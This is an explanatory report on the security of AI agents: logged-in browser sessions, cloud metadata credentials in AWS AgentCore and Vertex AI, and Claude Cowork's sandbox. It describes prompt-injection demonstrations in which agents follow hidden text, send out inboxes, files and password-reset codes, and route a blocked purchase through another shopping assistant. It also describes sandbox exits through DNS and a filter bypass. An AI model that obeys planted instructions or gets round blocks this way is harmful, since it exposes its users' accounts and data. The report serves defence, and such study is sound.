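People often want an agent to use websites where they have an account, such as webmail, shops and accounting services. The credential broker described above keeps an API key away from the agent, but it does little to protect a login session, because the agent has to work inside the account. The vendor can choose whose browser holds the session. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, used a browser on a machine hosted by OpenAI, and users signed in there to the sites a task needed. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, works in the user's own browser, where many accounts are already logged in.

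ChatGPT Work has replaced ChatGPT agent, and a feature called cloud browser now does the browsing, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. Claude in Chrome came out of beta in August 2026, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), although Anthropic still labels the version in the browser itself as beta.

### How a session cookie replaces the password

A login with two factors works roughly like this:

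1. The user enters a password and then a code, often from a phone. The website checks both.
2. The website opens a session and sends the browser a long random string, the session cookie.
3. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. The website recognises the string and treats the request as the user's, without asking for the password or the code again.
4. This goes on until the session expires, the user signs out or the website cancels it.

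Once a user has logged in, a website usually checks only the cookie, so anyone who copies it can get in, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* explains. In 2026, criminals copied Claude users' cookies to get into their paid accounts, according to ClawBeat's *Stolen Claude session cookies can reach corporate Gmail* (2026), a summary of a VentureBeat report. They used infostealers, malware that copies logins from infected computers. Anthropic signed out the affected accounts, removed saved payment cards and refunded the unauthorised charges.

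A hijacked agent can use a logged-in session without copying its cookie. When it clicks "Send" in a logged-in mailbox, the browser attaches the cookie as it would for the user, and the website receives a normal request from a browser it already recognizes. Some websites tie a cookie to one device to make stolen copies useless, which doesn't stop the agent because it is already on that device. Requiring the password again before a sensitive change does help, since the agent may not know it.

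A browser's same-origin policy stops a page on one website from reading the user's data on another. Agents weaken this protection because they can read a page in one tab and type what they read into another, as a person can. A hostile page may therefore get at the user's mail through the agent, even though the page's own code can't. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsers with built-in agents in 2026 and found that they differed widely in how much of this they allowed. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes extending the policy to agents. That would help, but the user would still have to approve exceptions, because many useful tasks involve carrying information between sites.

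### The browser on OpenAI's machine

The hosted browser keeps its own cookies and browsing data, and it can't use the open tabs, history, saved passwords, extensions or existing sign-ins on the user's computer, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A hijacked agent can therefore act only in accounts the user has signed in to in that browser or connected to ChatGPT another way.

The protection shrinks as the user signs in to more sites, because the sessions stay open after a task ends. ChatGPT agent kept cookies between tasks, and the cloud browser does too. OpenAI doesn't give a number of days for how long a login lasts, and the expiry is normally up to the website. Someone who signed in to an electricity company in September may still be logged in when the agent reads a hostile page in November. The user can clear the data manually in the settings, for one site or for all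 of them.

With ChatGPT agent, users logged in by taking over the remote browser, and OpenAI captured no screenshots while they were in control. The cloud browser normally shows a sign-in form instead. A second model first checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing, and then the username and password go directly to the remote browser without the main model seeing them. Both methods hide the password well, but the agent then goes back to work in the signed-in account and sees whatever is on the page.

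OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask the user before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked in 91% of the test cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. It asked every time before financial transactions and changes to who can see a document, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. These tests measured mistakes in ordinary work, so they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves when it is following an attacker.

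In OpenAI's injection tests in the visual browser, ChatGPT agent's model resisted 78% of attempts to make it send out data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. One version of Operator, the product ChatGPT agent replaced, had resisted 75% of the attempts that required fetching data. These scores are for the model without OpenAI's monitors and filters, and models have improved a great deal since July 2025.

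At launch, the agent's command line could also download only images and certain datasets, which left the browser as the obvious way to send data out. A "watch mode" paused the agent while it was logged in to a sensitive site, such as webmail or a bank, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI doesn't list a watch mode for the cloud browser, and it advertises that tasks continue after users close their computers. The agent still stops for sign-ins and for confirmation of bookings, payments and other actions that are hard to reverse. By default it also asks before opening a new website, which could block an attempt to send stolen mail to the attacker's site. Users can let ChatGPT decide instead. They can also turn the check off entirely, though OpenAI advises against that.

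### Claude in the user's own Chrome

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs its commands in a virtual machine with strict limits on outgoing traffic. Pluto Security, which analyzed the desktop app in 2026, found that Cowork browses by controlling the host's real Chrome through the extension, outside those limits. This design is deliberate, and Anthropic discloses it. In Pluto's test, the network filter blocked the agent from fetching a page from example.com, but traffic from Chrome doesn't pass through that filter.

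The Claude in Chrome extension puts Claude's tabs in their own group, but the separation is only visual. Pluto Security points out that the tabs run in the user's normal Chrome profile, with the same cookies and network access. If the user is logged in to a payroll site in another tab, Claude can open the site in its own tab and be logged in there too. Claude can also open sites that only work inside the office network if the user's computer can reach them.

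Claude can also run code in any page it has open. This can speed up an attack, because a script can go through a mailbox much faster than an agent that reads one screen at a time. Websites commonly mark session cookies so that code in the page can't read them, but the browser still sends them with requests that the code makes to the same site.

Anthropic blocks few kinds of sites by default. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists adult sites and known sources of pirated content as blocked. Anthropic's guidance on financial sites is inconsistent. According to the same page, Claude asks for permission before it opens one, but *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges as blocked by default. Neither list includes webmail. Company administrators can set their own allowlist.

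How often Claude asks for approval depends on the mode. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the default for the side panel, where the user types tasks: Claude works without stopping, and an automatic check reviews each action. Users can instead choose to approve each action themselves, or to skip both approvals and checks. In every mode, Claude is supposed to ask before it changes permissions, grants an authorisation, enters sensitive information or permanently deletes something. The list does not include sending email, though Anthropic advises users to supervise Claude closely when it sends messages in their name.

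Anthropic also forbids Claude to make purchases, create accounts or follow instructions it finds in emails and web content. Hijacking works by getting Claude to break the last rule, so that rule is only as effective as the training and classifiers that enforce it. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded less than 0.08% of the time in its own tests with Claude Opus 4.8.

Claude in Chrome also shares the browser with the user's other extensions. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes a flaw called ClaudeBleed that could let another extension give Claude orders as if it were the user. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic patches ShadowPrompt vulnerability in Claude Chrome extension* describes a different flaw, which let a hidden element on a web page take control of the Claude extension and which Anthropic fixed in January 2026. OpenAI's hosted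 browser doesn't load the user's extensions, so a rogue extension on the user's computer can't reach it this way.

The difference depends more on how the agent is set up than on which company makes it. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* mentions that OpenAI also has an extension that can use sessions already open in Chrome.

### Two hijacks by Zenity

In August 2026, researchers at the security company Zenity demonstrated the two attacks below, in which an attacker uses an agent in a logged-in browser. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports the details.

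In the first attack, the victim asked Claude in Chrome to summarise the latest emails. One of them contained invisible text, and Claude followed it. The researchers' code then ran inside the open Gmail session and sent the contents of the inbox to their server. They could also share every file in the victim's Google Drive with their own account. To take over the victim's Slack and X accounts, they started a sign-in or a password reset from outside, and the agent watched the mailbox for the verification code and sent it to them. OpenAI had warned of almost the same attack on its help page for ChatGPT agent, describing a malicious comment that sends the agent to fetch a reset code from Gmail.

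The second attack was on ChatGPT Atlas, an OpenAI browser that ran on the user's own computer. The user asked for help with a newsletter sign-up mentioned in a post on X, and a planted comment diverted the agent. In one version, it opened WhatsApp and sent a phishing message to every contact. In another, it went to Amazon, filled a basket and changed the delivery address. Atlas blocked the agent from pressing the final purchase button, so the agent told Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

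Zenity told Anthropic about its findings in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic classed them as "informative", a label that usually means a company sees no specific bug to fix. OpenAI acknowledged the report it received in January. In August, SecurityWeek reported that both problems were still unpatched and were difficult to patch because the attack uses the product's intended functions. OpenAI has since withdrawn Atlas (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*).

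These demonstrations show that the routes existed, but not how often they would work. They also provide no direct evidence about the cloud browser, which Notebookcheck points out was not among the five products Zenity attacked. All five were browsers or extensions on the user's side. However, the cloud browser now keeps logged-in sessions too, and access to a mailbox gives an attacker much the same powers wherever the browser runs.

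### One mailbox in two browsers

Suppose an events organiser asks an agent to list this week's replies to an invitation. She is signed in to 12 accounts in her everyday Chrome profile. One is her Google account, which covers mail and Drive. Seven of the other 11 let anyone who can read her email reset the password. One reply contains planted instructions. The agent follows them, and no safeguard stops it.

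| | Hosted browser, signed in only to Google | Her everyday Chrome profile |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and Drive | Open to the attacker | Open to the attacker |
| Accounts open at once | 1 | 12 |
| More accounts through password resets | Up to 7 | None that aren't open already |
| Total accounts within reach | Up to 8 | 12 |
| Sites on the office network | Out of reach | Within reach if her computer can open them |
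| After she closes her laptop | The agent can continue | The agent loses the browser |

The hosted browser starts with one logged-in account against Chrome's 12, but it loses more than half of that advantage because the one account is her mail, which an attacker can use to reset passwords on other accounts. Resets are still harder for the attacker, because they may trigger alerts on her phone and some services challenge logins from unfamiliar devices. If the task had needed only her electricity account, the attacker could have reached only that account through the hosted browser, but still 12 through Chrome. The choice between the two browsers therefore matters most for tasks that don't involve mail.

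After a hijack, the user has to sign out of all sessions in her Google account, undo any file sharing and check the seven accounts for new passwords. Clearing the cloud browser's cookies isn't enough with ChatGPT agent, and closing Chrome isn't enough with Claude in Chrome.

### What the precautions cost

An agent is safest when it isn't logged in to anything. Atlas had a logged-out mode, in which the agent ignored existing cookies and started without any logins, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. The cloud browser was logged out by design when it launched in July 2026. OpenAI's original instructions limited it to public pages, and a task stopped if a site required a login or a payment. It could look for a restaurant table or compare flights, but not compare tariffs inside a utility account or update records in accounting software, both of which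 OpenAI now lists as examples. OpenAI added sign-in within weeks, on 25 August, which suggests that public pages alone were too restrictive for the product it wanted.

An agent using a logged-out browser may also still have access to private data. Even the July version could combine public pages with information from connected apps, such as a tracking number from the user's email. A user who wants the full benefit of browsing logged out has to disconnect the mail app as well.

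A separate browser profile is an easier compromise, and Anthropic recommends one without access to banking, health or government accounts. Each Chrome profile has its own cookies and extensions, so the organiser could install Claude in a profile where she is signed in only to Google. That would cut the number of accounts open at once from 12 to one and keep her other extensions away from Claude. She would have to log in a few more times and remember to use the right profile. But a hijacked agent could still use her mailbox for up to seven password resets and reach sites on the office network.

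A dedicated mailbox for the replies, like the invoice-only one suggested for the bookkeeper, prevents the password resets because no other account depends on it. This is probably the most effective precaution for work that involves mail, but it is also the most trouble to set up. The agent can't look up old correspondence, its messages come from an address that guests don't know, and some services charge for each additional user. For some tasks, a connected app is a good alternative because its permission can be narrower than a full login, and OpenAI advises using one where it can do the job. A password manager helps less. 1Password's add-on hides the password and the one-time code from Claude, but Claude still works in the same logged-in session afterwards.

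Confirmation prompts don't reduce the agent's access, and they take up the user's time. They are most useful for rare actions that are easy to recognise, such as a payment, but even then the agent may reach the same result another way, as it did with Rufus. Users also become less attentive as prompts repeat. Pluto Security saw Cowork request access to a folder five times in one session, and a user who approves such requests from a phone may have to decide from the folder's name alone.

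Permission prompts are weakest when a hijacked agent requests access that the task also needs. The organiser asked the agent to read her mail, so she has no reason to refuse when it asks to open the mailbox. The side panel lets her approve the action once or allow everything on that website. If she chooses to allow everything, she may also have allowed the agent to send mail.

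## Amazon Bedrock AgentCore: cloud credentials served from inside the machine

The events organiser had to sign in to her accounts before an agent could use them. An agent on a rented cloud machine may have access without anyone signing in, because the cloud provider can give the machine its own identity. Programs on the machine get credentials for that identity from a local address called the metadata endpoint, and a hijacked agent can request them the same way.

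The best-documented example is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running AI agents on Amazon Web Services (AWS). Since September 2025, researchers at three security companies have demonstrated attacks that take credentials from its machines. None of them reports breaking out of a machine. Some of the attacks require a login to the customer's AWS account, which a dishonest employee or someone who stole an employee's key would have. Others start with a hijacked agent and require no account.

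### Why cloud machines have a metadata endpoint

A program in the cloud often needs other cloud services, for instance to read a file from storage, and it has to prove its identity to them. Developers can copy a permanent key onto the machine, but the key may then stay there, as it can on Devin's machines. The metadata endpoint, an address that works only from inside the machine, removes the need for a permanent key. The customer creates an execution role, a cloud identity with a list of permissions, and attaches it to the machine. AWS issues temporary credentials for the role and makes them available at the endpoint. A program fetches them, signs its requests with them, and fetches new ones before they expire.

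This is an improvement on permanent keys, but the endpoint responds to any program on the machine and can't distinguish a company's reporting script from code that an attacker has got an agent to run. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code or person inside the machine can obtain the role's credentials.

The first version of the metadata endpoint answered any ordinary web request, which made it a target for server-side request forgery. In that attack, someone gives a web application the endpoint's address to fetch, perhaps through a feature that previews links. The application fetches the credentials and shows them to the attacker.

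Version two requires a program to get a session token with a different type of request, then include that token in a header when it asks for the credentials. An attacker who can only forge requests can usually choose just the address, so the attack fails. Code already running on the machine can complete both steps, as any legitimate program can. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, therefore considers version one a serious weakness when attackers can only forge requests, but little more than a convenience for attackers who can run code.

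Whether version two stops a hijacked computer-use agent depends on the agent's tools. It doesn't stop an agent that has a command line. It probably does stop one that can only click and type in a browser, because that agent is in much the same position as a request forger.

### The four AgentCore resources

AWS starts a separate Firecracker microVM for each session and destroys it afterwards, so one user's session can't read another's memory or files. Four kinds of resource run in these machines, and BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* lists which of them need an execution role:

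| Resource | What it does | Execution role |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime | Runs the developer's own agent program | Required |
| Harness | Runs a ready-made agent loop on top of Runtime | Required |
| Code Interpreter | Runs code that an agent writes or a developer supplies | Optional |
| Browser | Runs a Chromium browser that an agent operates | Optional |

Developers can run the agent program in one microVM and its code or browser in others, which Anthropic's demo container didn't allow. Each microVM can have its own role. If a Code Interpreter or Browser has no role, its metadata endpoint returns no credentials.

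The Code Interpreter offers three network modes. In public mode, it can reach the whole internet. VPC mode connects it to a virtual private cloud, a private network that the customer configures inside AWS. Sandbox mode is for people who want isolation without building a network. AWS originally described it as "complete isolation with no external access", and most of the research tested that description.

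### Credentials from an isolated interpreter

Sonrai Security, a cloud security company, had already shown in *AWS AgentCore* that anyone with permission to run code in an interpreter could use the interpreter's role. Its September 2025 follow-up, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, tested whether Sandbox mode prevented this.

Inside the sandbox, most AWS services were out of reach, but requests to S3, Amazon's file storage service, succeeded, so the role's credentials had to be somewhere on the machine. AWS used a simple text filter to reject code containing the metadata endpoint's address, but the researcher easily got around it. He then used the credentials on a computer outside the sandbox, where they worked with an AWS service that the interpreter couldn't contact. Sandbox mode had limited where the code could connect, but anyone who copied the role's credentials could still use its other permissions.

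The attacker in this test was an account holder with permission to start a session and run code in it. That person doesn't need a hidden way to get the credentials out of the sandbox, because the interpreter returns them as ordinary code output. An outsider who hijacks an agent normally doesn't see that output and has to find another way to get the credentials out.

AWS replied that access to the metadata endpoint was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for limiting their roles. It also published a page explaining how credentials work in AgentCore, including in sandboxes with no other network access.

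### How name lookups carried data out

DNS provided the missing way out of the sandbox. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries*, published on 16 March 2026, describes a demonstration that begins with a hijacked agent. The attacker needs no AWS permissions in the victim's account, only a way to give the agent a file.

When a program looks up an internet name, it sends the name to a resolver, a server that finds the matching numeric address. The resolver forwards the query to a name server chosen by the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can run that name server and see the names looked up under the domain. If code in a sandbox looks up a name that contains stolen data, the attacker receives the data. The attacker can also send commands back by replying with addresses whose numbers stand for letters.

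AWS's resolver passes messages between the sandboxed machine and the attacker's server. The two never connect directly, so blocking the machine's own connections doesn't stop the messages. OpenAI's research agent reached its outside chatbot by the same route.

Moving data over DNS is slow, which makes it impractical for a large database but adequate for a set of credentials. BeyondTrust fitted up to 60 characters of data into each lookup and three into each reply. A 3,000-byte file, which grows to 4,000 characters when encoded, would need 67 lookups.

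In the demonstration, the researchers planted instructions in a spreadsheet file. An agent that read the file as part of its prompt would write code that followed them, and the interpreter would run it. The researchers then had a working command line over DNS, although ordinary web requests from the same sandbox still failed. They used the interpreter's role to list the storage buckets in a test account and read invented customer records, API keys and revenue figures.

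The attack works only if the application includes the file's text in the model's prompt and lets the model write code freely, and the model follows the planted instructions. BeyondTrust gives no success rate for that last step. Reading the storage buckets also required a role with access to them. Without one, the attacker would have got only what was already in the session, such as other files the user had uploaded.

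### AWS's response and the later fixes

BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. AWS reproduced it within days and deployed a fix on 1 November, but soon withdrew the fix for reasons it didn't specify. In December it decided to change the documentation instead. AWS said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", that Sandbox mode needed DNS to find S3, and that customers who wanted complete isolation should use VPC mode. It nevertheless rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and sent the researcher a $100 gift card.

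AWS allowed DNS lookups because customers wanted to use S3 from the sandbox. But a sandbox can resolve S3's names without resolving every name on the internet, and AWS's original wording gave customers no reason to expect it to do either. Unit 42 argues that people attach more powerful roles to an interpreter when they believe it can't communicate with the outside. This seems likely, though Unit 42 gives no figures.

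Unit 42 had independently found the same exit and reported it to AWS in November 2025. Its April 2026 article describes a narrower test than BeyondTrust's. The researchers ran their own code in an interpreter without first hijacking an agent, and they sent out only a dummy secret. They also found that AgentCore's metadata endpoint still accepted version 1 requests. This mattered most for Runtime, where outsiders normally can't run code but might exploit a request-forgery flaw in the developer's agent program.

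On 14 February 2026, AWS made version two the only option for newly deployed agents. Older agents kept version one unless their owners switched it off, and Trend Micro advises owners to update each runtime in each region. The change also covered new browsers and interpreters for customers new to AgentCore, but those of existing customers accept both versions by default. If a browser that accepts version one has a role, a hijacked agent might be able to display the credentials by opening the endpoint's address, although none of these researchers reports trying it.

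AWS eventually closed the DNS exit, on 15 April 2026 according to BeyondTrust. On 26 April, Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, repeated the lookups in all three network modes. In Sandbox mode, AWS's own names still resolved, but outside names did not. Of the addresses he tried, only S3 accepted a connection. Gebala thought AWS had made the change before Unit 42's article appeared on 7 April, but BeyondTrust's date is probably right because it was in direct contact with AWS.

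VPC mode, which AWS had recommended for complete isolation, did worse in Gebala's test. His private network had no internet connection, but it could still resolve outside names because AWS's resolver answers for any name unless the customer restricts it. When he turned on DNS Firewall, an AWS filter for lookups, and allowed only AWS's names, the outside lookups failed. He didn't send stolen data out through DNS, but BeyondTrust's method for doing so needed only working lookups.

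After the fix, the interpreter in Sandbox mode could still reach any S3 bucket, including one in a stranger's account. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* describes a demonstration in which a malicious file hijacked an AI application, and the attacker then exchanged commands and results with the interpreter through a bucket outside the victim's organisation. This worked even without an execution role. Sonrai doesn't call it a vulnerability, because S3 access is a documented feature and AWS can't know which buckets a customer needs. AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access" and names S3 as the service it can reach.

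### What an account holder can do

BeyondTrust's later study, which includes a test logged on 26 May 2026, covers all four resource types. The attacker has an identity in the customer's AWS account and wants the permissions of a more powerful role. The study doesn't involve prompt injection.

For Runtime and Harness, a single permission was enough to obtain the role's credentials. It lets its holder run commands as the machine's administrator, alongside the agent program. The model never sees these commands, so neither its training nor filters on its input can stop them. BeyondTrust read the credentials from the metadata endpoint with one request. AWS's ready-made full-access policy for AgentCore includes this permission, so people may have it without realising what it allows. Runtimes that authenticate callers through a separate login system reject the request.

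The Code Interpreter attack was much like Sonrai's and required permission to start a session and submit code. To attack the Browser, the researchers connected a program to the automation interface that agents use. A web page can't normally send the type of request that version two requires, but the program altered the browser's outgoing requests and obtained the credentials. A hijacked agent that controls its browser through code rather than clicks might be able to do the same. Neither attack worked on resources without a role.

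An attacker could also create a new resource and choose a powerful role for it. This required more permissions, including the right to assign that role. BeyondTrust suspects that most accidental escalation comes from companies giving this right to too many people.

AWS's view that this is expected has some merit. Anyone allowed to run commands on a machine can do whatever the machine is allowed to do, and ordinary AWS servers have worked this way for years. AWS therefore advises customers never to give a runtime's role more privileges than the people who can use that runtime have. The advice is sound but easy to break, since a company may let 50 employees use an agent so that they don't each need access to its database.

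### One theft under two roles

Suppose a company has 20 storage buckets, 15 passwords and keys in AWS's secrets store, 10 container images and 6 agents. One agent reads invoices from one of the buckets and adds them up. An attacker hijacks that agent and copies its role's credentials.

AWS's starter toolkit can create the role automatically. BeyondTrust and Unit 42 describe different permissions for that role, perhaps because they examined different versions. The table combines their descriptions and compares them with a role that can only read the invoice bucket.

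| What the thief can reach | Broad starter-kit role | One-bucket role | Who described the broad permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage buckets to read | 20 | 1 | BeyondTrust |
| Databases in Amazon's DynamoDB service | All, with full access | None | BeyondTrust |
| Saved passwords and keys | 15 | 0 | BeyondTrust |
| Container images to download | 10 | 0 | Unit 42 |
| Agents whose memory the thief can read or alter | 6 | 0 | Unit 42 |
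| Agents the thief can start | 6 | 0 | Unit 42 |

The saved passwords are probably the greatest loss. The stolen credentials expire, but the passwords stay valid until somebody changes them, and they may open systems outside AWS. The role's broad permissions also make one another more useful to a thief. Reading another agent's memory requires the memory's identifier, and Unit 42 found one inside a container image that the same role could download. The thief could also alter that memory to influence what the other agent later does for its users.

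With the one-bucket role, the thief gets only the invoices. That may still be a serious breach if they contain bank details, but the company knows exactly what it has lost and doesn't have to replace any passwords or examine the other five agents.

AWS's *Runtime Permissions* describes a narrower toolkit role than either company does. The role it describes has access to any container image and any AI model, but not to storage, databases or saved secrets. Someone who stole the role's credentials could still download the customer's code and run expensive models at the customer's expense. AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic roles "should never be used in a production system". AWS now recommends a newer tool, but warns that the policies this tool generates are also for development and testing only.

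An agent can also get too much access because somebody reused a role. BeyondTrust points out that one role can serve several AgentCore components. A role written for a component that needs saved passwords will also work for a Code Interpreter, which almost certainly doesn't need them.

### Vertex AI, Google's equivalent

Google's Vertex AI had a similar weakness in its default identities. For *Double Agents*, Unit 42 deployed an agent with a tool that read the metadata endpoint and stole the credentials of the identity the agent ran under, which Google creates and manages. Those credentials gave read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project and to some of Google's private container images, which could be downloaded. Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so the demonstration applies most directly to a company that deploys an agent from an untrustworthy source.

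*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a report for the security company XM Cyber, describes attacks that start from a low-privileged account. Someone allowed to update an agent could add code to one of its tools and take over the same Google-managed identity, which could read chat sessions, agent memories and storage. In a related Google product for large computing jobs, a user with read-only access could open an administrator's command line and use the credentials there to read and write company data.

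Google told XM Cyber that the services were working as intended. After Unit 42's report, Google documented the identities more clearly and recommended that customers supply their own, with only the permissions the agent needs. As with AWS, the default is too broad and the customer has to replace it.

### What limits the damage

The most reliable protection is to attach no role. A Code Interpreter that only does calculations doesn't need one, and neither does a Browser that only visits websites. Developers can keep any role the agent needs on Runtime and run the model's code in a separate interpreter without one. A hijacked agent may still misuse the tools Runtime gives it, but its code has no credentials to copy. Files already in the interpreter could still be sent out through S3.

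If an agent needs cloud access, Sonrai suggests replacing the interpreter's role with small functions that each perform one fixed operation, such as fetching an invoice by number. The agent can call these functions but can't browse the storage behind them. This resembles a credential broker with a much shorter list of permitted requests. The approach takes more work to build and suits predictable tasks better than open-ended ones.

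The Runtime role should be narrow because, as AWS explains, it applies to everything the agent does. AWS suggests that developers request more restricted temporary credentials for individual tasks. These help against mistakes, but a hijacked agent that can run code in Runtime could still get the full role's credentials from the metadata endpoint. AWS also recommends restricting requests by conditions such as the network they come from. This can make copied credentials useless elsewhere, but the hijacked agent can still use them from inside Runtime.

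Narrow roles also give much less protection if agents share a machine. According to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AWS added an option in August 2026 to run agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account, for work that exceeds the microVMs' eight-hour limit. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that agents sharing one of these machines can read each other's credentials. An invoice agent whose role covers only one bucket could then use the credentials of another agent that manages the whole database.

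Customers can require version two of the metadata endpoint on older runtimes, which takes little effort and stops simple request forgery. Text filters like the one Sonrai bypassed are no substitute. To block the other routes out, a customer can use VPC mode with DNS Firewall and a private connection to S3 that permits only named buckets. The network also needs to block direct connections to IP addresses, because AWS's *Network architecture* notes that DNS Firewall doesn't stop them. This setup is considerably more work than choosing Sandbox mode and may be hard to justify for an interpreter with no role and no sensitive files.

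Logs help mainly with investigating a theft, and the defaults leave large gaps. By default, CloudTrail, AWS's record of account activity, shows that someone created an AgentCore resource but not that someone ran code in it. Customers can pay to record those runs too, but the entries identify the caller and the time without including the commands. For Runtime and Harness, AWS automatically creates a separate log of commands sent through its interface, so a company can set an alert for any that mention the metadata endpoint. That log presumably omits commands that a hijacked agent runs with its own tools. For the Code Interpreter, customers must set up a log of submitted code themselves. BeyondTrust found no AWS log that shows what an automation program does inside the Browser.

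CloudTrail attributes anything done with stolen credentials to the agent's role. If the agent normally reads invoices, a thief reading the same invoices looks much like the agent. Requests from an unfamiliar network address or for a service the agent never uses would be clues. Google Cloud has a detector for the earlier step, when an AI agent fetches credentials from the metadata endpoint, but it rates these alerts as low severity by default, so a busy security team may not look at them promptly.

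## Claude Cowork: files sent out through an approved address

Code in AgentCore's Sandbox mode can connect to Amazon's storage service, including a stranger's storage bucket. Claude Cowork launched in January 2026 with a similar gap, except that the approved address was Anthropic's own. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the launch by the security company PromptArmor, describes how a document with hidden instructions got Cowork to upload a user's files to an attacker's account. This was a demonstration with no real victim.

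### The virtual machine on the user's computer

Cowork's users choose a folder, describe a task and leave Claude to work on the files, often by writing and running code. That code runs in a virtual machine because Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge shell commands the way many Claude Code users can. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold no matter what the user approved.

The first version of Cowork used the hypervisor built into macOS or Windows to run a Linux virtual machine with its own kernel and disk. Cowork mounted the chosen folder and a settings folder in the virtual machine, which had no access to the host's other files. The user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, the operating system's encrypted password store. A hijacked agent could therefore read or damage anything in the chosen folder, but it couldn't search the rest of the host's disk for a tax return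 or a saved password. Pluto Security analysed the macOS version in March 2026 and found that Cowork also wiped the session's disk each time the virtual machine started.

At first the agent loop, which calls the model and carries out its tool calls, ran inside the guest virtual machine too. This had a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command has to run inside it, so a persuasive prompt injection or a careless click can let a command run outside the sandbox. Cowork had no such process. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the guest.

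It also moved the local MCP servers, small programs that connect Claude to other software, out of the guest. They were hard to audit there and tended to break when the guest was due for an update, and some needed programs on the host, such as databases. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, organisations that had joined during the research preview were still waiting for the new design in June 2026.

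According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the tools for reading and writing files in local sessions now run on the host, where permission checks in the application keep them within the connected folders. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that Claude runs. But Claude can read files without running code, so a bug in the permission checks could expose files that the hypervisor kept out of reach in the original design. Hypervisors have been more reliable for Anthropic than its own software, so the change probably weakened security more than "minimal" suggests, but the original design often failed to start, which made the product less useful.

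Claude uses the mouse and keyboard on the user's real desktop, outside the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that no sandbox separates Claude from that desktop. Claude asks before using each application, but clicking a link in an approved application can open one the user hasn't approved. The browser control described earlier also runs outside the virtual machine.

On the Pro and Max plans, new tasks have run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers since 6 October 2026. Company plans can still use local sessions. The cloud sandbox can't reach private networks or metadata endpoints, and its login tokens expire within hours. Claude can still open the user's connected folders through the desktop app, so the move protects the user's computer from Claude's code but does little to protect the documents in those folders.

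### How traffic leaves the virtual machine

By the time Pluto Security examined the network controls, Anthropic had already changed them in response to PromptArmor. Pluto describes three layers.

1. The guest refuses to open sockets, the connection points that programs need to use a network directly. In Pluto's test, a web request and a direct DNS lookup both failed, so the simple DNS exit that AgentCore had left open wasn't available here.
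2. Programs send their web traffic to a proxy instead. For requests to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, the proxy decrypts the traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again, as Tracekit Box's proxy does. Cowork creates a new certificate authority for this at every start.
3. A filter on the host compares the name of each requested site with an allowlist. On company plans, the built-in list contained Anthropic's API, GitHub, the package registries PyPI and npm, and a few others, according to Pluto Security.

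The guest's firewall had no rules, and its main service ran with full administrator rights, so the protection depended on these layers and on the virtual machine itself. Pluto says the decrypting proxy runs on the host, but Anthropic, which built it, says it runs inside the guest. An attacker with full control of the guest might be able to tamper with a proxy there. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms, of which only two are outside the guest's kernel and would survive such an attacker. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin removed the network limits on the Windows version, but only with code already running on the host, which is why Anthropic doesn't count it as a security flaw.

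The allowlist doesn't cover web search or connectors, which link Claude to services such as email. In November 2026 guidance for companies, Anthropic also exempts web fetch, the tool that reads web pages for Claude, but limits it to search results and addresses the user has shared. That limit makes it harder for Claude to send out stolen data inside a web address the way Devin did.

### PromptArmor's demonstration

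The victim in PromptArmor's test connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork, uploaded a Word document found online, and asked Claude to use it to analyse the folder. The document looked like a Skill, a file of reusable instructions for Claude, but it also contained hidden text.

Claude followed the hidden text. It ran a command in the virtual machine that used the attacker's API key to send the largest file it could find to Anthropic's file storage service. Cowork never asked for approval. The file, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker could ask Claude questions about it.

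This test used Claude Haiku, a small model. PromptArmor also succeeded against the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scenario, in which a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide and Claude sent out customer records. PromptArmor does not report a success rate for either model.

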